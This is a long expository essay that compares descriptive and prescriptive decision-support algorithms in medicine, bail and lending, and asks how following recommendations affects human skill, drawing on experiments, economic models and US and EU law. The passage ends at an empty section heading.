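# Prescriptive and descriptive algorithms, and the loss of human skill when decisions are delegated

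## Algorithms that describe and algorithms that recommend

Doctors, judges, loan officers and pilots all work with decision-support algorithms, which take in data about a case and produce output a person can use to decide what to do. Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital with a fever and a fast pulse. Given her record, one system displays a 25% probability that she has a bacterial infection, and another displays "start antibiotics". A doctor who sees the percentage still has to decide whether it is high enough to treat her or whether to wait for a blood culture, while one who sees the instruction only has to accept it or find a reason not to.

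A descriptive algorithm outputs a statement about the case, such as a flag, diagnosis, score or probability, and names no action. A prescriptive algorithm names an action or ranks several. It is less obvious than it sounds that professionals who follow recommendations every day become unable to decide well without them, though many people suspect this. It is not at all obvious that recommendations damage this ability more than descriptions do.

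Writers on business analytics usually put a third class, prediction, between description and prescription. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025), for instance, has a table that defines descriptive systems as those that analyse past data to show what happened, and prescriptive systems as those that build on both descriptive and predictive data. For the question of skill, prediction belongs with description, because the doctor must still choose the action whether a system gives a 25% chance that the patient has an infection now or a 25% chance that she will have one tomorrow.

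Recommendations also vary in strength. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which some physicians saw a recommended treatment and others saw only options to avoid. Both outputs are prescriptive because they sort actions into better and worse, but a physician who knows only what to avoid must still choose among the other options. The wording on the screen doesn't always show whether an output works as a recommendation. If a hospital requires its staff to treat every patient with a red flag, the flag has the effect of a recommendation, although the prescription comes from the hospital's rule and not from the software.

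### Four stages of automation

Research on cockpits and control rooms offers a more exact way to distinguish algorithms that describe from those that recommend. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided what a machine can take over into four functions, roughly in the order a person handles a problem.

| Stage | What a system could do for the feverish patient | Kind of system |
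|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Collect her temperature, pulse and laboratory results and put the abnormal ones at the top of the screen | Descriptive |
| Information analysis | Combine them into a 25% probability of infection | Descriptive |
| Decision and action selection | Display "start antibiotics" | Prescriptive |
| Action implementation | Run the pump that delivers the drug | Carries out the choice |

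An algorithm goes from describing to recommending when it moves from information analysis to decision selection. Before that point, its output concerns the patient's condition, and one can check it against the facts. For example, of many patients with a 25% score, about a quarter should turn out to have an infection. A recommendation also requires a judgment of how bad a missed infection is compared with a needless course of drugs.

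Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. At the selection stage, a system might list several treatments, recommend one, order it unless the doctor objects within a minute, or order it without asking. "Degree of automation" refers to both how many stages a system performs and how fully it performs each. This measure ranks systems only roughly. For example, there is no clear order between a system that does the whole analysis but recommends nothing and one that does no analysis but offers a tentative list of treatments.

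A machine can also perform only one of the stages. A doctor may make the diagnosis herself, type it in and receive a treatment recommendation, or she may receive an automatic diagnosis and choose the treatment without help. The skill she stops using therefore depends largely on which stage the machine performs.

### Seeing and choosing

Perceiving what is there and choosing what to do are different skills, and a doctor can be good at one and mediocre at the other. Perceptual skill is the ability to notice things such as a shadow on an X-ray, a small growth on the bowel wall, or a patient who looks sicker than her test results indicate. Choosing what to do requires weighing treatment against delay, one drug against another, and likely benefit against harm for a particular patient.

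Descriptive algorithms take over observation and some of the diagnostic reasoning, but leave the decision to people. Prescriptive algorithms take over the decision, and often the earlier steps too. A system that displays "start antibiotics" has usually computed the probability of infection first, so a doctor who goes straight to the instruction practises neither assessing the patient nor choosing the treatment.

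The best-known evidence of skill loss involves a descriptive algorithm. Endoscopists who had routinely used AI during colonoscopies found precancerous lesions less often when they worked without it, with the rate falling from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (Communications of the ACM, 2025). The AI only marks suspicious spots on a video image and doesn't recommend anything, so the decline did not come from following recommendations.

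Seeing and choosing are both learned skills, which are much narrower than the capacity to think. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) accept that handing work to AI can impair particular skills but doubt that it erodes basic cognitive abilities, because even deliberate training barely changes those abilities and mostly improves performance on the trained task. The argument is plausible but indirect, since an ability that does not improve with practice might still decline with neglect. Still, it gives some reason to look first for losses in specific skills, and to distrust claims that a tool makes people generally stupider.

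### Reliance, dependence and loss

*Delegation* means letting a system settle all or part of a decision that a person would otherwise make. A hospital can delegate by policy, or a doctor by habit, and people now also delegate to general-purpose chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes long conversations in which a chatbot gave highly prescriptive guidance on medical treatment, money, parenting and relationships, and users appeared to accept the answers with little deliberation. The researchers selected conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distorting what people do, so the examples show that such delegation happens, but not how common it is.

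*Reliance* is narrower. It means letting a system's output determine one's decision in a given case, whether or not the output is right. Reliance is not wrong in itself, since a doctor who relies on a correct recommendation treats her patient correctly. Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 article set much of the vocabulary, used "misuse" only for overreliance, which they linked to monitoring failures and biased decisions.

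*Automation bias* means following a system's wrong output when other available information contradicts it, or failing to look for that information. Suppose a system recommends an antibiotic and the patient's chart records a severe allergy to it. A doctor who orders the drug without opening the chart shows automation bias. If she had no way to discover the allergy, ordering the drug would still be a mistake, but it wouldn't be automation bias.

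*De-skilling* is the loss of a skill through disuse. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work through which people learn it. Natali (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, calls much the same thing "upskilling inhibition". Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, add "mis-skilling", where learners absorb the AI's errors as correct practice. They see these as dangers of handing over complex work such as clinical reasoning, but they count handing over rote tasks as a benefit because it frees attention for harder ones.

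It can be hard for an observer to tell which of these is happening. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) retell the case of a second-year resident who had a "flawless" AI-generated note but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it when asked. The resident may never have learned to reason through such a case, or may have known how and not bothered that day.

One can find out by measuring *unaided performance*, meaning how well the person does the task with the tool switched off, and comparing it with that of similar people who never used the tool. Suppose a doctor picks the best treatment in 70 cases out of 100. With a tool she reaches 85, and when it breaks down she falls back to 70. She has lost only the tool's help. Now suppose she falls to 60, while similar colleagues who never used it still manage 70. This is *dependence*, meaning that she performs worse without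 the tool than she would have if she had never relied on it. De-skilling can cause it in an experienced doctor, and never-skilling can cause it in a new one. The drop from 85, which people tend to notice, mostly reflects how good the tool was.

### Two older arguments

The worry long predates modern AI, and it has two sources that people often run together.

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Braverman argued that modern management rests on control over the decisions workers make on the job. His main example was Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". A machinist in Taylor's day chose the speed of the lathe, the depth of the cut, the shape of the tool and many other settings; Taylor worked with twelve variables. In 1880, at the Midvale Steel Company, he began experiments that lasted twenty-six years and included between 30,000 and 50,000 recorded tests.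 He reduced the results to a slide rule that gave the best combination of settings for each step, which fits the definition of a prescriptive algorithm fairly well. His machinists then had to follow instructions based on those data instead of using their own knowledge and experience.

Braverman called the general pattern the separation of conception from execution. Managers plan the work, and workers carry out the plan without needing to understand it. In his account, this was the purpose. Taylor had written that his system would reach its full possibilities only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments", and therefore cheaper, ran almost all the machines. Workers are easier to replace once their knowledge has moved to the planning office, so they have less bargaining power. Taylor defended the system by saying that everyone would move up, labourers to machinists' work and machinists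 to foremen's. Braverman did not accept this, though he granted that the growth of technical and administrative jobs made the effect on the working population as a whole more complicated.

The other argument does not depend on employers wanting cheap labour. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, where designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator the rest, which is largely abnormal cases. Handling these takes practised physical skills, which deteriorate without use, and knowledge of how the process behaves. People build up that knowledge only by acting and seeing what follows, and retrieve it well only if they use it often. So automation removes the routine work that kept the operator competent, then hands over control when something has gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reported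 a concern that the first people to supervise an automated plant still rely on their experience of running it by hand, which later generations will not have.

Most of Bainbridge's paper concerns machines that act on their own, but she also considered computers that advise. An operator who follows advice, she wrote, reacts more slowly and in a less integrated way than one who works out the sequence of actions, and "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'". Her remark sums up the suspicion about prescriptive algorithms, but she drew on scattered studies of process operators and had no measurement of how much skill people lose by taking advice, or how quickly.

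"De-skilling" means different things in the two arguments. Braverman claims that jobs come to require less skill, so that the employer can hire someone who never had it. Bainbridge is mainly concerned with the ability of the person who stays in the job. Either can happen without the other. A machinist may keep all his skill while working for a firm that no longer pays for it, and a doctor's judgment may fade while her post, salary and formal responsibility stay the same. The definition given earlier, loss of a skill through disuse, follows Bainbridge.

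### The chain from recommendation to lost skill

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reported in June 2026 that 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in a survey of US health-care workers worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. But an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) found little empirical evidence so far that AI will cause widespread de-skilling among professionals. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, notes that the few existing reports often seem to contradict each other. For example, the endoscopists got worse, while radiology residents who had examined X-rays with AI made fewer errors.

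Part of the difficulty is that "recommendations cause de-skilling" combines several claims. On this account, the doctor treating feverish patients receives recommendations and keeps following them, so she gets less practice at choosing treatments. Her skill at choosing then falls. This leaves her less able to judge the next recommendation herself, so she relies on it more, and the cycle repeats.

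Each step in this chain could fail. The doctor may reject the recommendation, or follow it only after working out her own answer, and so lose no practice. Her skill may last for years with very little practice. She may become less skilled without noticing, and so rely on the system no more than before. The chain could also start without a recommendation, since a doctor who waits for a flag before she looks closely could lose the skill of looking in the same way.

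## What must be added to turn a prediction into a recommendation

To get from the feverish patient's 25% to "start antibiotics", someone must judge how bad each mistake would be and know what the drugs would do for her.

### The threshold

Let B be the benefit of treating the patient now, compared with waiting, if she has the infection. Let C be the harm of treating her if she doesn't, counting side effects and the contribution to antibiotic resistance. If she has the infection with probability p, treatment brings an expected gain of pB and an expected loss of (1 − p)C. Treating is better than waiting when

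pB > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the doctor should treat when

p > C/(B + C).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of B to C, so the units don't matter.

Suppose one hospital sets B at 4 and C at 1. Its threshold is 1/5, or 0.20, which is below the patient's probability of 0.25. The expected gain from treating her is 1 and the expected loss is 0.75, so the screen displays "start antibiotics". A second hospital worries more about resistance and sets C at 2, which raises the threshold to 2/6, or about 0.33. The expected gain is still 1, but the expected loss is now 1.5, so the screen displays "wait for the blood culture". Both hospitals use the same model and get the same prediction for this patient. They disagree only about how bad a needless course of antibiotics is, and a doctor who sees only the final instruction can't tell that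 anyone made that judgment.

The two hospitals disagree only about patients between 20% and 33%. Both would treat a patient at 90% and wait at 5%. The patients they disagree about are the close cases, in which a doctor's own view would count for most. But she can't tell which patients these are, because "start antibiotics" looks the same on the screen at 21% as at 95%.

An organisation's budget can also set the threshold, as Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a review of prediction in courts, hospitals and social services. If a programme has ten places, the threshold is the tenth-riskiest applicant's risk score, and it drops when money arrives for an eleventh place. A recommendation to turn someone away then depends on the number of places as much as on anything about that person.

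### What the action would change

B is partly a matter of fact, because it depends on what antibiotics do. Doctors know roughly what antibiotics do for a bacterial infection, so the software need only predict whether the patient has one. For many other decisions, the effects of acting are less well known, so a prediction of this kind is not enough.

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because umbrellas keep people dry and carrying one doesn't change the weather. In a drought, a person deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain, which they can't learn from a forecast.

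Suppose the hospital's software predicts death within a month instead of infection. One patient has a 40% chance of dying without a particular drug and a 38% chance with it. Another has a 10% chance without it and a 4% chance with it. A system that ranks patients by risk puts the first patient at the top of the list, though the drug would lower the second patient's risk by 6 percentage points and the first's by only 2. In *Beyond Prediction*, Athey (2017) made the same point about firms trying to keep customers, noting that the ones most likely to leave are not necessarily the ones a special offer would persuade to stay.

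Liu and colleagues write Y(0) for a person's outcome without the action and Y(1) for the outcome with it. A risk score estimates the average Y(0) for similar people. A recommendation needs the average of Y(1) − Y(0), which is much harder to estimate because nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person. Past records can provide that estimate only under strong assumptions. If doctors gave a drug to patients who looked especially ill, and did not record how they looked, the treated patients may have died more often even though the drug helped them. And if doctors gave it to every patient with a certain condition, the records contain no evidence about what would have happened to those patients without it.

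Most risk models don't reliably estimate Y(0), the outcome without treatment, because their developers train them on the outcomes of treated and untreated patients together. Suppose a hospital has always treated people with weak immune systems immediately, and most have survived. A model trained on its records will score such people as low risk, and a doctor who delays treatment because of that score will remove the prompt care that made their risk low.

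One American scheme scored people claiming unemployment benefit by how long they were likely to stay on it, and required those with high scores to use employment and training services. Black and colleagues (2003), whose study Liu and colleagues discuss, built a model that predicted time on benefit better than other states' models did. But they found that predicted time on benefit was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, so better predictions did not produce better recommendations about whom to send.

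An agency may still have decent reasons to act on risk alone. It may think that the worst-off deserve help first, even if others would gain more from it. Or the action may work so well for nearly everyone that differences in its effect hardly matter. Liu and colleagues give the example of a project in Los Angeles that predicts who will become homeless and offers them cash. If a large payment almost always prevents homelessness, predicting who needs it is enough. But that is a substantive assumption about the payment, and the prediction provides no evidence for it.

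### How prescriptive methods choose an action

In the most common design, predict-then-optimise, a model estimates the probability of each outcome and a second program picks the action with the lowest expected loss. The antibiotic threshold is the simplest example of this design.

This would give the best possible decisions if the probabilities were exactly right, but they never are, and the size of an error is a poor guide to the damage it does. With a threshold of 0.20, a model that reports 0.15 for a patient whose true probability is 0.25 gets the decision wrong. A model that reports 0.60 when the true probability is 0.90 is three times as far off but still gets the decision right. Some researchers therefore train the model to minimise the harm from the resulting decisions instead of the error in its predictions. Others skip the prediction and train a rule that goes straight from the patient's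 data to an action, which leaves the doctor no probability to look at.

*From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2020) proposes a method that works directly from past cases. It weights each past case by its similarity to the present one, calculates what each possible action would have cost in each of those cases, and picks the action with the lowest weighted average cost. In symbols, it chooses the action z that minimises the sum of w × c(z, y), where w is the weight of a past case, y is what happened in it, and c(z, y) is the cost of action z given y. The weights can come, for example, from the nearest neighbours, the few past cases that most resemble the present one.

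Suppose a hospital pharmacy must decide how many doses of an antibiotic to stock for a weekend. Three similar weekends used 10, 12 and 20 doses, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A wasted dose costs 1 and a missing dose costs 9. The weighted average of past demand is 12.6, so a pharmacist who followed the forecast might order 13. The average cost of stocking 13 is 14.4, mostly because demand might reach 20 again. The average cost of stocking 20 is 7.4, so the method recommends 20. The forecast was sound, but it didn't account for how much worse it is to run short than to throw doses away.

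In the pharmacy example, stocking a drug doesn't change how many patients need it, so one can calculate what any order would have cost on any past weekend. When the action affects the outcome, as treatment does, each past case shows only the result of the action taken, and the causal difficulties apply again.

A system can also recommend without anyone writing down costs. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) describes a neural network that predicts which therapy clinicians would choose for a breast cancer patient, based on what other physicians chose in the past. The output is strictly a prediction about doctors, but a physician can read it as a recommendation. The weighing of benefits and side effects is implicit in thousands of past decisions, so nobody can identify a separate cost term.

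### Prediction and judgment

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe recent AI as a fall in the cost of prediction. They separate prediction from judgment, by which they mean working out how good or bad each action would be in each possible state of the world. In the fever example, p comes from the model, and B and C come from judgment.

They argue that judgment becomes more valuable when the price of prediction falls. Suppose that, compared with waiting, giving antibiotics to an infected patient has a value of 4 if she is otherwise healthy, but −4 if she is so frail that the drugs would do more harm than the infection. Treating an uninfected patient has a value of −2 in either case. If the doctor knows only that the probability of infection is 0.25, the expected value of treatment is 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, for the healthier patient and −2.5 for the frail one. The doctor should wait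 in both cases, so there's no point in working out which kind of patient she has. But if a test shows with certainty that the patient is infected, the doctor should treat the healthier patient and not the frail one, so she needs to be able to tell them apart.

Better prediction doesn't always make judgment more valuable. A doctor with a perfect test never treats an uninfected patient, so she no longer needs to know how bad that mistake would be. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2018) presents a model in which prediction and judgment are complements only as long as judgment is not too difficult, and much depends on whether better prediction lets a firm fully automate the decision.

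Still, the distinction is the clearest reason to suspect that recommendations affect skill differently from predictions. A doctor who receives a percentage may have to exercise judgment more often than before. If the doctor instead receives "start antibiotics", a developer or a hospital committee has already settled B and C. The distinction doesn't establish whether the doctor actually does the weighing in either case.

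### Whose values

Zeiser objects to hidden judgments because they can make a decision less the user's own, a concern separate from the loss of skill. He imagines a recruiter, Susan, who cares about diversity and team spirit and is wary of workaholics. Her software ranks the applicants, but she can't see how it weighs experience against education or how it treats a commitment to gender balance. If she follows the ranking, the choice reflects values she has never endorsed, and in that respect it is less her own. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. The gap can exist when the software has made no factual mistake, and even when the values built into it happen to match Susan's, because she didn't know what they were.

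One might reply that a doctor who follows a national guideline also borrows other people's values, and few people think her decisions are any less her own. Zeiser accepts that some borrowing is unavoidable, but he worries that developers make many of these choices by intuition and don't record them, so users cannot examine them. That seems right, but it applies more to undocumented recommendations than to recommendations in general. A hospital could print "assumes that a missed infection is four times as bad as a needless course" under the instruction, or let the doctor change the number.

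Software can instead describe the situation and leave the value judgments to people. If a system classifies a mole as potentially cancerous, the doctor and patient can still decide whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone. But Zeiser concedes that descriptive systems aren't neutral either. Their developers choose what to measure, whose data to collect and which errors to tolerate. Some health-care programmes, for example, try to identify the patients with the greatest medical need by predicting their future costs, because billing records contain costs. A doctor can apply any threshold to such a score, but it still ranks patients by predicted cost.

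Values shape the measurement in both descriptive and prescriptive systems, which narrows the difference between them without removing it. A recommendation adds a second set of values, about what to do given the measurement. A doctor who is given a percentage can replace only this second set with her own.

### Labels, colours and chatbots

Applying a cut-off to a probability brings it closer to advice. Labelling a patient positive when her predicted risk exceeds some number t is mathematically the same rule as treating her when it exceeds t. A screen that turns red at 20% sorts patients exactly as the hospital with B = 4 and C = 1 would, but it is still descriptive because it names no action. A doctor who sees only "high risk" can't compare the patient's predicted risk with her own threshold, as she could if she saw "25%".

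Someone may have chosen the cut-off to keep the number of alerts manageable, rather than to mark the point at which patients should be treated. In one evaluation that Liu and colleagues cite, a widely used American model for detecting sepsis produced alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Lowering its cut-off would catch more of them but produce even more alerts. The absence of an alert on that system is weak evidence that a patient is well, but a busy doctor could easily take it as permission to move on.

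Organisations often convert scores into advice in a separate step. For a time, Cook County, Illinois, used a table that turned defendants' risk scores into recommendations to judges about supervised release, which is release before trial under conditions such as electronic monitoring. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear how the thresholds in the widely circulated table for these scores were set. The table directed supervision to people who would be at high risk without it, but this would reduce risk most only if supervision also helped those people most.

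Chatbots can also make prediction and recommendation hard to separate by giving both in one answer. A doctor who types in a patient's fever and pulse may read that a bacterial infection is quite likely and that she should not delay antibiotics. Often the answer gives neither a figure for the probability nor a threshold for treatment. The doctor can ask for the probability alone and weigh the options herself, but she has to think to ask.

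### Where the law draws the line

American and European law both have to sort these systems, and neither sorts them simply by whether they describe or recommend.

In the United States, a 2016 statute exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must use medical information such as patient records and clinical guidelines to support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in non-binding guidance, whose current version is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January.

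The FDA's guidance distinguishes a recommendation from a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive". A list of treatment options counts as a recommendation, even if the software ranks them, but a single answer generally counts as a directive, which makes the software a device. The 2022 version applied this distinction strictly. Under the 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, calls this a significant departure.

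The FDA sometimes regulates software that recommends a treatment less strictly than software that only detects or predicts a problem. Software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics can be exempt from the device requirements. Software that detects sepsis from a patient's records and sounds an alarm must meet them, even though the alarm names no treatment. Systems that highlight abnormalities in a medical image, as the colonoscopy AI does, must meet them too. The FDA is also lenient towards a score for the risk of future heart trouble, but not towards one for the risk in the next 24 hours.

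According to the FDA, automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information. Cooley complains that the agency supports this claim with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. The FDA's guidance recommends that developers disclose the software's inputs, methods, data and validation results, but its list does not expressly include how the software weighs one kind of mistake against another, so a doctor could receive everything on the list and still not know whether C was 1 or 2.

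In the European Union, the classification can depend on how people use the output. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted this article in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

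In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. It also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

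The European Commission has since proposed to rewrite Article 22. The digital-rights campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In the summer of 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, an analysis of the wider package by the law firm Noerr, reported no decisive progress in the negotiations.

Nathan Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) that, under the ruling, the same score can be a decision at a bank that automatically rejects everyone below a cut-off and mere information at a bank that treats it as one factor among several. This is awkward for the credit agency, which has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know which kind of bank will buy the score. A rejected applicant, meanwhile, can't see how the bank used it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice made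 this easier for applicants in October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) explains that it can now be enough to show that the refusal came soon after the bank received the score.

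## What changes when advice comes as a recommendation

A recommendation goes further than a prediction by specifying an action, though the person who reads it can usually still refuse. Its effect is hard to measure because it tends to arrive with new information. When a hospital installs software that displays "start antibiotics", its doctors get both a better estimate of infection risk and an instruction at once. To separate the two effects, researchers have to keep the information the same, or nearly so, and change only its form.

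### One output, two wordings

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The instructions told them to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

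One group decided without AI. The others saw the output of a language model, worded either as a recommendation (the model "thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag (it "has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the recommendation version advised medical help, the flag version showed no flag, so both versions carried the same information. The instructions had already linked violence to calling the police, so participants who saw a flag needed little thought to tell which action it implied.

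Some participants saw the output of a deliberately biased model. The researchers had trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 2,000 short example sentences so that it suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Anyone who followed its suggestions would treat those men more harshly than others in the same situation.

The table gives the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means a factor made no difference to the odds of calling the police, and a ratio of 1.5 means it raised them by half.

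| Effect on the odds of calling the police | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: man is African-American | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: man is Muslim | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Clinicians: model suggests the police | – | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts: man is African-American | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: man is Muslim | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |
| Non-experts: model suggests the police | – | 3.82 | 0.99 |

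Every ratio in the "biased recommendation" column differs significantly from 1, and no other ratio in the table does. Biased recommendations made both clinicians and non-experts discriminate, but biased flags did not. Neither group discriminated measurably without AI, but the summaries stated race and religion outright, which may not provoke the same prejudices as a name, an accent or a photograph.

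The evidence that wording matters is much weaker for race than for following the model. For race, the clinicians' 95% confidence interval runs from 1.06 to 2.25 with recommendations and from 0.76 to 1.65 with flags, so the two effects may not really differ. For following the model, their intervals are 1.81 to 4.40 with recommendations and 0.57 to 1.33 with flags, which don't overlap.

Ignoring the flags was good here because the model was biased, but flags also had less influence than recommendations when the model was unbiased. Clinicians' odds of calling the police rose by a factor of 2.74 when the unbiased model recommended it and by 1.57 when it raised a flag, and non-experts hardly responded to its flags. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have disregarded the biased flags because there were too many to be believable, but they didn't test this. The calls also had no correct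 answers, so the experiment can't show which wording leads to better decisions overall.

### Bail in Kentucky

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines judges' real bail decisions, whereas people in an online experiment have little to lose by choosing wrongly. In Kentucky, a court officer telephones a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail and describes the case, and the judge sets bail in a few minutes. From March 2011, officers used a checklist that scored each defendant from 0 to 24 on factors such as earlier failures to appear in court. A score of up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. Officers could tell the judge the risk level but not the score.

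A law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

The law recommended release without money bail in 90% of cases, while judges had been granting it in only 32%. To match the judges' existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14. After the change, lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

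Part of that rise might still be due to information. Officers could leave out the risk level until the law required them to mention it, so some judges may have been hearing the prediction for the first time. Albright estimates how often judges had already been hearing it by looking at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Defendants just on the low side were 7.9 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just on the moderate side before the law, and 9.9 points more likely after it. If hearing the label has the same effect on every judge, judges must have heard it in about 7.9/9.9, or 80%, of cases before the law.

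At the border between moderate and high risk, the recommendation changes too. Before the law, defendants just below this border were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Afterwards, they were 12.7 points more likely, an increase of 6.2. The label could account for a gap of at most 8.1 points at this border. If a fifth of judges began hearing the label only after the law, that explains at most 1.6 points of the increase, leaving 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants just above the border got lenient bail, so the recommendation made it 30% to 40% more common in these marginal cases.

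A simpler check gives a similar result. Some defendants had committed only a misdemeanour and had no points, so any judge could see they were low risk without hearing a label. The share of this group given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright cites some supporting evidence from elsewhere. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied sentencing guidelines and found that judges' sentences moved with the recommended sentence even when someone had miscalculated it. In a study of US immigration detention, releases fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release, but the predictions changed at the same time.

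### Blame and the cost of disagreeing

Albright argues that the recommendation changed who would take the blame. Judges have a reason to be harsh, because everyone can see the mistake when someone they release commits a crime, but when they set bail so high that a harmless person stays in jail, nobody learns what he would have done outside, so nobody can prove they were wrong. Under the new law, a judge whose decision turned out badly could say she had followed the legislature's recommendation, which made leniency safer for her even if it was no safer for the public. Judges in New York, for example, said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

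The results also fit other explanations, because Albright observed what judges decided, not what they feared. Some judges may have deferred to the statute because its recommendation of release showed what the legislature thought was right. Having to give a reason for disagreeing, even a two-word one, also makes it slightly easier to agree. A recommendation from a software company would have less authority than a statute, so the 30% to 40% figure may not apply in a hospital.

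*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models how this works. A judge chooses between jail and release. Let J be the harm of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, and R the harm of releasing someone who commits a crime or fails to appear. By the same reasoning as for antibiotics, she should release a defendant when the probability of trouble is no more than J/(J + R). If J is 1 and R is 3, her threshold is 25%.

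Now suppose an algorithm recommends jail. This could change her beliefs, since the algorithm may have found something worrying in the defendant's record. If she raises her estimate of the risk from 15% to 22%, she should still release him, because 22% is below her 25% threshold. But the model adds a personal penalty, D, which she incurs only if she releases someone against the recommendation and it goes badly. Her threshold becomes J/(J + R + D). If D is 2, it falls to 1/6, or about 17%, and she jails him. The recommendation has changed her preferences as well as her beliefs, since she still thinks the risk is 22% and the harms to the public are unchanged.

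The same formula can describe judges' decisions in Kentucky. If a recommendation to release reduces R as the judge sees it, say from 3 to 2, her threshold rises from 25% to 33%, and she grants lenient bail to people she would previously have treated harshly.

The penalty could be an audit, a lawsuit or a hostile newspaper story. It could also be psychological. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. A judge may treat the recommended action as the normal one, so a bad result after departing from it feels like a loss she caused.

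McLaughlin and Spiess prove that people follow recommendations more often as the penalty for wrongly overruling them grows. If the penalty is large enough, a judge overrules the algorithm only when she is certain, and what she alone knows, such as how the defendant answered questions in court, rarely affects the decision. The effect is generally strongest when the evidence is poor, because she is then most likely to be wrong and penalized. In some situations a recommendation leads to worse decisions than no advice. That couldn't happen if she used it purely as information, since she could always ignore it. Because of the penalty, the best recommendation is not always what the algorithm would do if it were in charge. If judges are too reluctant to overrule "jail", for example, the algorithm should recommend jail less often.

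The penalty is a plausible assumption of the model, but it could apply to risk scores too. A doctor may read a high score as an implicit recommendation to order a test, and she would find it awkward to explain in court why she sent home a patient with a 90% risk. Descriptive and prescriptive algorithms therefore differ in the blame she could face mainly in close cases, where only a recommendation makes clear which choice she would have to defend.

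The reason someone follows a recommendation affects how much skill they keep. A judge who follows it because she fears blame for departing from it may still work out her own answer first. This gives her some practice, but she never finds out how her own choices would have turned out. Court records don't show the difference between her and a judge who never thought about the case.

### Judges who overrule the algorithm

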